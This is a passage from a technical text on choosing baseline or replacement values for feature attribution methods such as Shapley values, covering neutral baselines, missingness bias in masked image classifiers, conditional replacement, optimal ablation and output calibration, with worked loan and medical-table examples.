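In the last row, the formula predicts the direction of the gap correctly but greatly overestimates its size, because it treats the curve as a parabola that keeps rising, whereas a probability levels off at 1. The formula is useless for a decision tree. A tree's output is flat except at its thresholds, so the derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the formula predicts no gap, however large the real one is. Running the model on a sample of the data and averaging the outputs is safer and takes little compute.

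The gap also depends on the output being explained. The loan model's score is linear in $z$, so its average is −2, the same as the score at zero. The gap therefore appears in explanations of the model's probability but not of its score. However, attributions for the score are in log-odds, which many readers find harder to interpret.

### An output that favours neither decision

The decision switches at $z=0.67$ if the bank rejects applicants whose default probability is above 50%, and at $z=0.20$ if the cutoff is 20%. Izzo and colleagues call the model's output at the switching point the neutrality value, $\alpha$, and argue that a baseline should produce exactly this output. The attributions then add up to the difference between a case's output and the threshold, which is often what a rejected applicant wants to know.

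When a model has more than one feature, many inputs produce the same neutral output. Suppose the loan model also uses standardised savings, $z_2$, and its score is $-2+3z_1-z_2$. With a threshold of 50%, a neutral baseline needs a score of 0. The table shows attributions of the score for an applicant with $z_1=1$ and $z_2=0$, whose score is 1.

| Baseline $(z_1,z_2)$ | Score of the baseline | Debts | Savings |
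|---|---|---|---|
| Average, (0, 0) | −2 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Higher debts only, (0.67, 0) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Lower savings only, (0, −2) | 0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| Same percentile, (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Nearest to the applicant, (0.7, 0.1) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The last four baselines are all neutral for the decision, but they lead to different conclusions about whether savings helped, hurt or made no difference. Choosing between them requires a further rule.

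Izzo and colleagues choose the baseline in the fourth row. They call a baseline fair if it moves every feature to the same percentile, counted in the direction that raises the output. For a model with one layer, where feature $j$ has the weight $\theta_j$ and the cumulative distribution $C_j$, the fair baselines are

$$x_j^p=\begin{cases}C_j^{-1}(p) & \text{if }\theta_j>0\\[2pt] C_j^{-1}(1-p) & \text{if }\theta_j\le 0\end{cases}\qquad\text{for } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

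In the example, the neutral fair baseline has $p=0.69$, which puts debts at the 69th percentile and savings at the 31st. The scaled zero is also a fair baseline here, with $p=0.5$, because the mean of a normal distribution equals its median, but it is not neutral.

They prove that a fair and neutral baseline exists for any one-layer model if the activation function is continuous and monotonic, the features have continuous distributions, and the model can output $\alpha$. At $p=0$ every feature has the value that lowers the output most, so the model gives its smallest output, and at $p=1$ it gives its largest. The output changes continuously as $p$ rises, so it must equal $\alpha$ at some $p$. The proof also suggests finding the baseline by starting at $p=0$ and raising $p$ in small steps until the output is close enough to $\alpha$.

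The continuity condition excludes binary and categorical features. For example, if $b$ can only be 0 or 1 and the score is $-2+3b$, the probability is either 0.12 or 0.73, so it cannot be 0.5.

Neutral values are harder to find for networks with several layers, because raising a feature may increase the output for some inputs and lower it for others. Izzo and colleagues split such a network into many one-layer models, copying each unit once for every unit it feeds, and work backwards from the output to find a neutral baseline for each copy. A network with two hidden layers of 10 units and one output needs 100 baselines, and one with three such layers needs 1,000. The computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. The copies can also have different baselines for the same feature, so there may be no single neutral applicant to inspect.

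They compared their baseline with zero, the average, a sample of the data and the observation farthest from the case. In one test they removed features step by step and measured the absolute log-odds of the prediction, which is zero when a classifier is undecided. Only their own baseline made this value fall steadily to zero on both the synthetic datasets and a dataset of credit-card clients, partly because they chose a baseline with log-odds of zero.

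The retraining test described earlier, in which zero did well on the synthetic data, is more independent. The neutral baseline came first on the credit-card data, which have 23 features, but the test used a balanced sample of only about 300 of the 29,351 clients to keep the retraining manageable. A baseline that is neutral for the decision may therefore rank features somewhat better on real data, but the evidence is thin. Its main advantage is that it lets us answer a different question than the average does.

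Morasso and colleagues also put the baseline on the decision boundary but choose a different point for each case, aiming for the nearest one that lies among the training data. Their search starts at the case and moves towards randomly chosen examples of the opposite class, taking smaller steps as the predicted probability approaches 0.5. They tested this method only on synthetic data. The largest dataset consisted of simulated brain images with 5,290 pixels, 53 of which carried information.

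One reason for choosing the nearest point is that it makes the attributions positive. In a linear model this has an awkward result. If the score is $s$ and the weights are $w_i$, the nearest neutral baseline gives feature $i$ the attribution

$$\phi_i=s\,\frac{w_i^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

In the loan model, the method therefore attributes 90% of every applicant's score to debts and 10% to savings. Someone with average debts whose savings are five standard deviations below average has a score of 3, of which the method attributes 2.7 to debts. Morasso and colleagues recommend looking separately at the accumulated slope and at each feature's distance from the baseline, which would at least show that only the savings are unusual.

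When a model has many classes, being undecided means giving all of them about the same probability. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, looks for the input that comes closest to this by maximising the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

$$H=-\sum_c P_c\ln P_c .$$

For ten classes, the entropy $H$ of the model's prediction is 2.30 if all classes are equally likely and 0 if the model is certain. Tan argues that most baselines, including zero, are uninformative to people but not to the model. For example, a black image is decisive evidence for a classifier that separates black images from white ones.

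Tan also used this measure to test how neutral zero is. He trained fully connected and convolutional networks on handwritten digits, with the pixels rescaled to run from −0.42 to 2.82, and gave them uniform images of every shade in that range. For some networks the entropy was highest close to zero. For two others, including an ordinary convolutional network with a more elaborate architecture, it was highest far from zero. Networks trained for the same task can therefore differ in whether zero is neutral, and plotting entropy against shade shows whether it is for a given network. However, the input that gives the highest entropy may not look like a digit, so it can be neutral for the output and still be unlike anything in the training data.

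### An average value in an unlikely place

Zero is the most common value of a normally distributed standardised feature, but it can be a very unlikely value for a particular case. If two standardised features are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9 and the first is 2, the second has an expected value of $0.9\times2=1.8$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-0.9^2}=0.44$. A zero in its place is about four standard deviations too low. In general, the distance is

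$$\frac{|\rho z_1|}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

standard deviations, so it grows with the correlation and with how unusual the remaining feature is. At a correlation of 0.9, it exceeds three standard deviations for about 15% of cases.

Testing the fully pruned input does not reveal this, because (0, 0) lies at the centre of the data, where cases are densest. When only the first feature is kept, the model receives (2, 0), and only about one case in 37,000 is more extreme than that. Nearly all the coalitions in a Shapley calculation mix kept values with zeros in this way.

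Whether the mixtures do any harm depends on the model. Suppose the features are readings from two thermometers in the same oven, and the model outputs 1 (an alarm) if the first reading exceeds the second by more than 1.5. With readings of 2 and 1.8, the thermometers agree and the output is 0. Replacing the second reading with zero raises the difference to 2 and sets off the alarm. The first thermometer then gets an attribution of +0.5 and the second −0.5, although nothing is wrong and fewer than one in a thousand real cases would raise the alarm.

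Marginal replacement has much the same problem. When only the first reading is kept, it would set off the alarm in 69% of draws, compared with about 0.1% for conditional replacement. A model that added the two readings would not react to their disagreement, so replacing one with zero would do no harm.

With enough features, an all-zero input is unusual. If 100 independent features each follow a standard normal distribution, nearly every case lies between 8 and 12 units from the origin, so a model may never have made a prediction for one that is average on every feature.

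### What grey and black patches do to an image classifier

Researchers have studied the effect of unfamiliar fills most closely in images. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) introduced the term missingness bias for the systematic shift in predictions that the substitute values cause. They blacked out square patches of photographs from ImageNet. The predictions of ResNet-50, their main example of a convolutional network, moved towards a few unrelated classes out of ImageNet's 1,000, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently in response to the pattern of black squares.

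They measured the effect in three ways on 10,000 images. The first was the entropy of the predicted classes, which falls when predictions concentrate in a few classes. In ResNet-50 it fell sharply as more patches were blacked out. The second was the share of images whose predicted class changed. This rose quickly even when they covered the least important patches first, which suggests that the black squares affected the predictions more than the lost content did. The third was how close in meaning the new class was to the old one, according to WordNet, a database of word relationships. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the network's predictions were largely unrelated to what remained visible.

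The comparison model was a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and can process any number of them, so patches can be left out altogether. With patches left out, its predictions stayed spread over the classes and usually remained sensible. Even with black patches, the transformer showed much less bias than ResNet-50, so how neutral a fill is depends on the network.

Jain and colleagues repeated the test with patches in the dataset's average colour, the case most relevant to standardisation, and with patches in random colours. The results were close to those for black patches. The same bias appeared in several other convolutional networks, though it was weaker with very large patches.

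Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the difference between masking with black and masking with average grey. They also compared both with their own method, layer masking, which keeps ResNet-50 from processing the covered area. The figures below are averages over all levels of masking, from a clear image to a fully covered one.

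| Covered patches | Accuracy, random order | Accuracy, most important first | Class entropy, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.18 | 0.34 | 2.57 |
| Average grey | 0.24 | 0.37 | 3.29 |
| Layer masking | 0.58 | 0.48 | 5.65 |

Grey does less damage than black, but most of the damage remains. All three methods hide the same parts of the image, so lost content can't explain the differences within a column.

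The order of removal supports the same conclusion. Covering the most important patches first should do more harm than covering random ones. This is true with layer masking, but with black or grey fill, covering random patches does more harm. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to scattered squares looking like a maze or crossword, while the important patches usually form one block.

A fill can also make a feature look less important than it is. A grey patch in the exact shape of the sunglasses it replaces can still lead the network to predict "sunglasses", so removing them barely changes the prediction.

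The bias carries over into explanations. Jain and colleagues tested LIME, which switches off parts of the image at random and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. They ran it with eight fill colours for the switched-off parts and compared the parts it ranked highest. For ResNet-50, rankings from different colours agreed barely more than random rankings would.

Tables and graphs have no crossword class, so a scaled zero may not distort predictions as much there. The image results show that filling with the correct average can fail badly, and that the predictions alone are enough to detect the failure.

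### Measuring missingness bias

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) defines missingness bias as a distance between two sets of class frequencies. In its example, a model finds a tumour in a brain scan but answers "healthy" when zeros replace irrelevant parts of the scan, although the tumour is still visible. If this happens often, the share of "healthy" predictions rises.

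Let $p_c$ be the share of the original inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and let $q_c$ be the share after randomly chosen features have been replaced. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_c q_c\ln\frac{q_c}{p_c},$$

which is zero if the frequencies match and grows as they move apart. With the natural logarithm, its unit is the nat. If a model assigns half of the original cases to each of two classes, and the split becomes 80 to 20 after zero-filling, the bias is

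$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5}=0.376-0.183\approx0.19\text{ nats.}$$

Sridhar and colleagues credit Jain and colleagues with the measure, although the earlier paper used entropy. The two are equivalent if the original predictions are spread evenly over $K$ classes, because the divergence is then $\ln K-H(q)$, the drop in entropy. Entropy can mislead when the classes are uneven. If a fraud model flags 5% of the original payments and 50% of the filled ones, the entropy rises, which looks like an improvement, but the KL divergence of 0.83 nats shows the problem.

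The KL divergence can also miss changes in the model's predictions. If equal numbers of cases switch from each class to the other, the class frequencies stay the same and the measured bias is zero. Counting the individual predictions that change would reveal these switches, but the count would also include changes that are reasonable after a loss of information.

A more serious difficulty is that the frequencies can shift even when the fill is exact. Take a model that adds ten independent standardised features and flags the quarter of cases with the highest sums. Zero-filling is exact for this sum, as for any linear score, and the average score stays at zero however many features are pruned. But pruning features brings the sums closer to zero, so fewer reach the threshold. With half of the features pruned, the model flags 17% of cases and the measured bias is 0.02 nats. With nine of the ten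 pruned, it flags under 2% and the bias is 0.22 nats, more than in the 80–20 example.

Once every feature has been replaced, all cases become the same input and get the same class, whatever the fixed baseline is. A large value at high pruning rates is therefore weak evidence against zero unless it can be compared with something.

### A test for the model at hand

The following test needs only the model, its scaler and a sample of perhaps a thousand cases that were not used for training.

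1. Run the model on the all-zero input. Compare the output with the average prediction over the sample and with the decision threshold, using the same output that the explanations will describe.
2. Replace a random 10% of the features in each case with scaled zeros, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. Prune columns that belong together, such as one-hot columns, as a group. For a graph, prune whole nodes.
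3. At each rate, record the class frequencies, their KL divergence from the original frequencies, and the average prediction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the same features pruned, but use marginal replacement and average the model's output before assigning a class. This serves as the comparison.

For the loan model with only debts, the first step gives a prediction of 0.12 for the all-zero input, an average prediction of 0.28 and a threshold of 0.50. Zero is a sensible baseline for explaining how an applicant differs from one with average debts, but a poor one for explaining how the applicant's risk differs from the population average or why the bank rejected the application.

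All the pruning rates matter for Shapley values. The formula gives the coalitions of each size from 0 to $d-1$ a combined weight of $1/d$, so nearly empty inputs count as much as nearly complete ones. A method that removes only one feature at a time depends only on the lowest rates. Sridhar and colleagues used the same 10% steps for three medical tables but replaced pruned values with means instead of zeros.

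The comparison in step 4 separates the effect of the zeros from the effect of losing information. For the model that adds ten features, the averaged scores equal the zero-filled ones, so the two curves coincide and the zeros are harmless despite the 0.22 nats. If the zero-filled curve rises well above the other, the model is reacting to the zeros themselves. If both curves are high, the cause may be the loss of information or the unrealistic combinations that both kinds of replacement create. The correlations between the features help distinguish these causes. For a pair correlated at 0.9, a few cases in which one value is extreme and the other has become zero are worth checking.

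## Choosing another replacement when zero fails

If a model handles scaled zeros poorly, its pruned inputs need a different replacement value. The simplest alternatives use only the training data, while others need many extra runs of the model, access to its raw outputs, or a second model. For comparison, zero-padding takes one model call per coalition.

### Better fixed values

The simplest fix is to replace zero with the mean for each type of node. In the payment network with 90 customers and 10 merchants, turnover has a mean of 6.8 and a standard deviation of 14.4, so the customers' mean of 2 scales to −0.33 and the merchants' mean of 50 scales to 3.0. Using these values for pruned customers and merchants still takes one model call per coalition, and it gives pruned merchants a turnover that is realistic for a merchant.

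However, the filled value can reveal the node's group. If the node's type is also an input, and a coalition prunes both type and turnover, a turnover of 50 still identifies the node as a merchant. Part of the type's effect then stays in the baseline output and is left out of the attributions. Customers and merchants also have different baseline outputs, so their attributions are not directly comparable.

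For a categorical feature, one can run the model once with each possible value and weight the outputs by how common the values are. The model that multiplies $z$ by a regional rate of 10, 4 or 0 has 60%, 30% and 10% of customers in the three regions. Scaled zeros in the regional columns put 0.6 in the column for region A, so the model applies A's rate and outputs $10z$. Running all three regions gives the correct average, $7.2z$, but takes three calls instead of one. When a coalition prunes several categorical features at once, this method needs a call for every combination of their values.

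A real case can also serve as the baseline. Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, explain a predicted house price by comparing the house with one similar house, much as an estate agent would. Pruned features take the reference house's values, which again takes one model call per coalition. Features that are the same in both houses get no attribution, and if only one feature differs, it gets the whole difference in predicted price. In one example, having 430 square feet less than the reference lowers a house's predicted price by $27,000.

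A baseline taken from a similar house always has a real region and a real number of bathrooms. The coalitions still mix features from two houses, but the mixture is less likely to be absurd when the houses are similar. The method's weaknesses are that choosing a different, equally similar house can change the attributions, and that an unusual house may have no good match.

### Averaging over background rows

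Marginal replacement starts with a random sample of training rows, called the background. For each coalition, one copies the kept values into every background row, runs the model on all the rows and averages the outputs. With 100 rows, this takes 100 model evaluations per coalition.

Replacing a pruned input with many values sampled from the data, and averaging the model's outputs, fixes the problems caused by using one value to represent a whole distribution. These problems arise with skewed counts, measurements with two peaks and curved responses, and when an input gets no credit because its value is normal.

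The sample has to be large enough that its sampling error is small compared with the attributions. In the loan model with debts only, the predicted probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.33, so the average is uncertain by about 0.03 over 100 rows and about 0.01 over 1,000 rows. The applicant with $z=0.2$ has an attribution of −0.08, which is only just distinguishable from zero with 100 rows. Using the same rows for every coalition avoids the random differences between coalitions that fresh rows would add.

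Using more rows does not remove implausible combinations. Richman and Wüthrich (2023), in *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP*, give an example from French car insurance. Drivers who make no claims move down a scale of surcharges over the years, and no driver under 25 has reached the lowest level. Marginal replacement still creates drivers under 25 at that level, and we cannot tell from the data whether the model's predictions for them are right.

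### Drawing values that fit the inputs that remain

Conditional replacement avoids these drivers, but it needs a model of how the features vary together. The calculation is simplest if the standardised features are jointly normal with correlation matrix $R$. For a coalition $S$, the pruned features then have the mean

$$m_{\bar S}=R_{\bar SS}\,R_{SS}^{-1}\,z_S$$

and the covariance matrix $R_{\bar S\bar S}-R_{\bar SS}R_{SS}^{-1}R_{S\bar S}$. One draws perhaps 100 sets of values from this distribution, runs the model on each and averages the outputs. The number of model calls is the same as for marginal replacement, and the matrix calculation adds little.

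With the two thermometers, hardly any of these draws set off the false alarm that a scaled zero caused. A variant that takes less compute replaces the pruned input with its conditional mean, which is 1.8 when the first reading is 2, and runs the model once. This gives the exact average prediction for a linear model, but for a nonlinear model the prediction at the average input generally differs from the average prediction.

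Real features are rarely jointly normal. One alternative to assuming normality is to fit a separate model of the pruned features for each coalition, but ten features have more than a thousand coalitions. Another is to fit one flexible model that covers them all. Errors in either kind of model carry over into the attributions. Even with a perfect model of the features, the earlier objection still applies, because a feature the predictor ignores can get credit for being correlated with one it uses.

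### Eight removal rules for the same house prices

Xu and colleagues also compared the common removal rules on house sales in King County, Washington, using a tree-based model chosen by an automated search. To put the attributions on one scale, they took 500 random pairs of houses and divided the difference in the attribution of floor area by the difference in floor area, which gives a price per square foot.

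| Removal rule | Average, dollars per square foot | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 95 | 0.08 |
| Mean | 149 | Not reported |
| Values spread evenly over the range | 170 | 0.21 |
| Marginal, all training data | 172 | 1.83 |
| Marginal, summary of the training data | 260 | 2.74 |
| Conditional | 234 | 1.71 |
| TreeSHAP, a fast method for trees | 158 | 0.19 |
| Comparable house | 189 | 0.08 |

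Zero and mean replacement gave different results, so zero evidently was not the average in this pipeline. With standardised features, zero would correspond to mean replacement, shown in the second row. Mean replacement is 13% below marginal replacement and plain zero is 45% below, so using the mean recovers most of the difference with much less computation.

The two marginal rows show that summarising the training data can be risky. Replacing the data with a few cluster centres is a common way to save time, but in this test it raised the price per square foot by half and saved no time.

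The rules can disagree more for a single house. Marginal replacement attributed −$97,000 to a floor area of 1,360 square feet, and conditional replacement attributed −$316,000. Nobody knows the correct value, so these figures show how much the rules disagree but not how far either is from correct.

Xu and colleagues favour comparison with a single house, mainly because its explanations are more intuitive and quick to compute. The price per square foot it gives also varied less from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of 139 compared with at least 214 for the other rules. This is partly because the measure itself compares pairs of houses. They also conclude that the method is robust to how one picks the pairs. Random and comparable pairs did give nearly the same average, but their statistical test found a difference between the two distributions (p = 0.0004).

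### The constant that does the least damage

One can also search for the constant that suits the model. Li and Janson do this for internal activations in a method called optimal ablation. Let $f(X;a)$ be the model's output when the constant $a$ replaces the component, and let $L$ measure the difference between two outputs. The optimal constant is

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[L\bigl(f(X;a),\,f(X)\bigr)\bigr].$$

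They argue that a replacement can hurt a model's performance in two ways: deletion, which removes information the model needs, and spoofing, which inserts false information. Spoofing can make the model treat the case as a different one or give it a combination of inputs that did not occur in training. Every constant deletes the same information, so the constant with the smallest loss does the least spoofing.

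Drawing the replacement at random cannot give a lower expected loss than using the best constant. The expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses of the individual constants, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them.

In GPT-2 small, on the sentences about who received the apple, the optimal constant caused 11% as much loss as zero for the median component, 33% as much as the mean and 18% as much as a randomly drawn value. Ranking the components by their loss under the optimal constant gave a correlation of 0.907 with the reference method, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation.

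The same definition works for an input feature. For a linear model and squared error, the optimal constant is the mean, so a scaled zero is already the best choice. For the health score $-z^2$, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Z^2-a^2)^2\bigr]=3-2a^2+a^4 ,$$

which is 3 at the scaled zero and falls to its minimum of 2 at $a=1$ and $a=-1$. Both values produce a score of −1, the population average. A patient with $z=0$ then gets an attribution of +1, as under marginal replacement, where the scaled zero gave nothing.

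Li and Janson start from the mean and search by gradient descent, which moves the constant step by step down the slope of the loss. In this example, the slope at the mean is exactly zero, so the search would never leave it. Starting slightly to one side solves the problem. A decision tree's output is flat between its thresholds, so one has to try a list of candidate values instead.

The search for the best constants takes many runs of the model but is done only once, and evaluating each coalition afterwards takes one run. When several features may be missing together, the search should prune random sets of features, because the best constant for one feature can depend on which others are missing.

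A single constant still cannot represent a spread of outcomes. In the late-payment example, the model adds one point for the 20% of customers with at least two late payments. The best constant is any count below two, which adds no points and has an expected squared error of 0.2. Marginal replacement averages the predictions before comparing them, so it gives everyone 0.2 points and reduces the error to 0.16. Li and Janson's result about random replacements doesn't cover this kind of averaging.

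### The constant that gives the simplest explanation

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, look for the constant that makes the explanation simplest. They split the model's output into effects of combinations of inputs, each of which counts only when all its members are in place. The effect of a combination $S$ is

$$U_S=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T).$$

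The Shapley value shares each effect equally among the members of its combination. A bad baseline, according to Ren and colleagues, breaks one genuine effect into several spurious ones. They illustrate this with

$$f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1-2)(x_2-3)$$

and the case (3, 4), for which the output is 1. With the baseline (2, 3), pruning either input makes the product zero. There is a single effect of 1 for the pair, and each input gets ½. With the baseline (1, 1), there are four effects: 2 with everything pruned, −4 for $x_1$, −3 for $x_2$ and 6 for the pair. The attributions become −1 and 0.

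Ren and colleagues used these effects to measure how well a replacement removes inputs. They added up the sizes of all the effects that remained in partly masked images, subtracted the amount pure noise would produce, and divided by the total for the original image. A low ratio means masking removed old effects without creating many new ones. They used 20 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

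| Replacement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned constant | 0.22 | 0.12 |

On the digits, replacing inputs with zero left the images with stronger effects than they had before masking. The mean worked well on the digits, slightly better than conditional replacement, but it was the worst choice for the photographs. Its success on one kind of data is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another. The learned constant had the lowest ratio on both datasets, but it was also the only replacement fitted to a closely related goal.

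Ren and colleagues use gradient descent to reduce the changes in output that inputs cause in small coalitions, where spurious effects tend to appear. They do this instead of minimising the effects directly because the number of combinations doubles with every input. Starting the descent from zero or from the mean led to nearly the same constants. They list heavy computation as the method's shortcoming, although only learning the constants requires it.

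They also tested the attributions on artificial formulas with known answers. The learned constants gave correct Shapley values for 100% of the inputs, compared with 83% for zero, 73% for the mean and 66% for conditional replacement. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the known answers rest on the same principle of simplicity that the method uses. The inputs were also all 0 or 1, and zero was the correct baseline for most of them.

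The baseline that gives the simplest explanation is sometimes zero on the standardised scale. For the product $z_1z_2$ of two standardised features, zero is the only baseline that leaves a single effect. For a linear model, every baseline gives equally simple effects of one feature each. Their total size, the sum of $|w_i(x_i-b_i)|$ over the data, is smallest when each $b_i$ is the feature's median, which for a rare binary feature is the value meaning "absent".

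A learned constant can also end up far from the data. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, prevent this by starting the constant at the feature's mean and keeping it within a small distance of that mean. Standardised features have a mean of zero, so their constant stays close to zero.

### Training with masked inputs

A network can learn to treat a mask value as missing information if it often receives that value during training. Richman and Wüthrich leave the original model $f$ unchanged and train a second network $g$ to predict $f$'s average output given only the kept inputs. The procedure has four steps.

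1. Standardise the continuous features and calculate the average prediction of $f$ over the training data.
2. Find the training cases whose prediction is within 0.1% of that average, and choose the one closest to zero as the mask value $m$.
3. Build a training set from three equal parts. The first contains the original cases with their predictions. The second contains copies of $m$ with the average prediction as the target. In the third, each feature of each case is replaced by its entry in $m$ with probability ½, and the target is still the prediction for the complete case.
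4. Train $g$ to minimise the squared error. If $f$ is a network of the same design, start from its weights.

The third part produces conditional replacement. Many complete cases look the same once some of their features are masked, and the single answer with the smallest squared error is the average of the model's predictions for those cases. For the thermometers, a first reading of 2 with the second masked would give an alarm probability near 0.1%, and this doesn't require modelling the readings themselves.

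The mask value would be zero if the all-zero input gave the average prediction. In the loan model, that input gives 0.12 and the average is 0.28, so the mask value is set to $z=0.36$, where the prediction is 0.28. An applicant whose debts are really at $z=0.36$ and an applicant whose debts are unknown should then get the same output, so the network doesn't have to fit two different outputs to the same input. Richman and Wüthrich also tried a mask value of 2 for every feature, which is far from the data. In theory a large network should handle this equally well, but training was harder.

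This choice removes the contradiction only for a fully masked input. Suppose $f=z_1+z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ have a correlation of 0.8 and masked values are replaced with zero. The input (2, 0) should give 2 if the second value really is zero, but 3.6 if it is masked. The network receives the same input in both cases, so its output has to be a compromise between the two. An extra column that records which values are masked would resolve this. Richman and Wüthrich similarly add a "masked" level to categorical features.

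They tested the method on 678,007 French car insurance policies. With nothing masked, the second network's error on new data was 23.847, compared with 23.849 for the original model. With everything masked, it was 25.446, compared with 25.445 for a constant equal to the average. The network therefore nearly matches its target in both cases. There is less evidence for the coalitions in between, but when only the driver's age was left unmasked, the network followed the original model's average prediction at each age, including for young drivers, where marginal replacement went wrong.

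After training, each explanation takes one call per coalition. With ten features and 10,000 cases to explain, that is about 10 million calls, compared with a billion for averaging over 100 rows. However, the attributions describe $g$, so any difference between $g$ and $f$ affects them unnoticed.

The alternative is to retrain the original model on masked inputs and use the retrained model for both prediction and explanation. The explanation then describes the model in use, which is no longer the original one.

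### Correcting the output afterwards

Sridhar and colleagues keep both the model and the fill, and correct the output. Their method, MCal, works on the logits, the raw scores that a classifier turns into class probabilities. If $u$ is the vector of logits for a masked input, MCal replaces it with

$$R(u)=Wu+b .$$

To learn the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$, one masks random features in a set of cases and runs the model on each case with and without the mask. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the corrected output for the masked case and the class the model chose for the complete case. Cross-entropy is low when the corrected output gives that class a high probability. This requires no true labels, and because the objective is convex, gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

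The damage usually grows with the number of pruned features, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate map for each removal rate, such as 10%, 20%, and so on up to 90%. Each coalition uses the map with the closest rate. Fitting one map took at most five seconds in their tests, and evaluating a coalition afterwards takes one call. With $k$ classes a map has $k^2+k$ parameters, which is 6 for two classes but about a million for a thousand classes. They suggest a diagonal $W$ when there are too few cases to fit all the parameters.

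### What MCal did for three medical tables

The tests on tabular data used XGBoost, which builds a model from many decision trees. Sridhar and colleagues replaced the pruned features with their means, so for these models the first column shows what replacing them with zero would do if the features were standardised. The figures are missingness bias, the shift in class frequencies, averaged over the removal rates.

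| Dataset | Mean filling | XGBoost's own missing values | Retraining | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet | 0.117 | 0.081 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.006 | 0.00002 |
| Cardiotocography | 0.106 | 0.285 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

Mean filling was clearly not neutral by this measure. Part of the shift may reflect lost information, which can change class frequencies even when the fill is exact, and the study didn't test marginal replacement for comparison. A second set of mean-filling results shows biases of 0.120, 0.144 and 0.070. The paper describes both procedures in the same way and doesn't explain why the results differ, so gaps of a few hundredths mean little here.

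XGBoost can accept missing values, which it sends down a default branch at each split. Treating pruned inputs as missing doubled the bias on one dataset and nearly tripled it on another. If few values were missing in training, XGBoost had little data for choosing the default branches, which may explain the increase.

MCal beat retraining on all three tables, but the comparison favoured MCal, which had a separate map for each removal rate against a single retrained model. With a single map, MCal usually did worse than retraining. On brain scans, retraining did better even than MCal with separate maps, with a bias of 0.0007 compared with 0.007.

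Lower bias also does not guarantee a better explanation. Sridhar and colleagues report improved LIME and SHAP rankings for the brain scans, but they give no such results for the tables.

### What a corrected output cannot repair

For a model with two classes and a single log-odds score $s$, MCal amounts to replacing $s$ with $as+b$. If the same map applies to every coalition, all the Shapley values of the score are multiplied by $a$. The constant $b$ cancels, because it appears on both sides of every marginal contribution. If $a$ is positive, the features keep exactly the same order, however misleading the fill was. (Attributions of the probability can change order, because the probability is a curved function of the score.)

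Separate maps can change the order, but only through differences in $a$. Suppose $a=1$ at every removal rate and only $b$ varies. If $b_0$ is the correction with everything pruned and $b_d$ the correction with all $d$ inputs in place, the Shapley value of every feature changes by

$$\frac{b_d-b_0}{d}.$$

With ten features, $b_0=1$ and $b_d=0$, each of them gets an extra −0.1, including any that the model ignores.

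The method also cannot restore information that the fill destroyed. In the regional model, pruning one column gave a customer a rate of 0, so the output was 0 whatever the value of $z$. If that output were a log-odds score, every such customer would have the same score and get the same correction. Only a different fill can make the output depend on $z$ again.

The training target also matters. With everything pruned, all cases have the same logits, so the best correction trained on the model's chosen classes returns the share of cases in each class. In the loan model, 25% of applicants count as likely to default at a 50% cutoff, so the corrected output is 0.25. Training on the model's original probabilities instead would give their average, 0.28.

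### From symptom to replacement

The numbers below are model calls per coalition, excluding any one-off fitting or training. The figure of 100 assumes a background of 100 rows, and small attributions may require more.

| What the data or the tests show | Replacement | Calls | Fault that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explained score is linear in the standardised features | Scaled zero | 1 | No credit through correlated features |
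| Zero-filled and marginal results agree at every pruning rate | Scaled zero | 1 | Both may create unrealistic combinations |
| The question is how a case differs from an average one, and the average is a realistic case | Scaled zero | 1 | No credit for average values |
| The data mix groups with different averages | Mean of the group | 1 | The fill reveals the group |
| Pruned categories turn into blends or arbitrary codes | Every category in turn, weighted by frequency | One per category | Calls multiply with several categories |
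| Readers need a concrete comparison | A similar real case | 1 | Depends on the chosen case |
| The reader asks why a case passed or failed a threshold | A baseline that is neutral for the decision | 1 | Many baselines qualify |
| Skewed or two-peaked features, or average values that the model rewards | Marginal | 100 | Unrealistic combinations |
| The same, with too many cases for averaging | Learned constant | 1 | One value for a whole spread of outcomes |
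| The model reacts when correlated features disagree | Conditional | 100 | Credit for features the model ignores |
| The same, with many cases to explain | Second network trained with masks | 1 | Explains an approximation |
| Predictions drift towards one class, and the fill has to stay | MCal | 1 | Cannot recover lost information |
| The links of a graph matter, not only its features | Deleting nodes or masking links | 1 | Changes the structure around the remaining nodes |

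## Judging the explanation without building in the same bias

A fidelity score measures how much a prediction changes when someone removes the inputs that an explanation names, or keeps only those inputs. Let $E$ be the named inputs and $D$ all the inputs, and let $v(S)$ again be the output with only the coalition $S$ in place, in this case the probability of the predicted class. The two versions of the score are

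$$\text{Fid}_+=v(D)-v(D\setminus E),\qquad \text{Fid}_-=v(D)-v(E).$$

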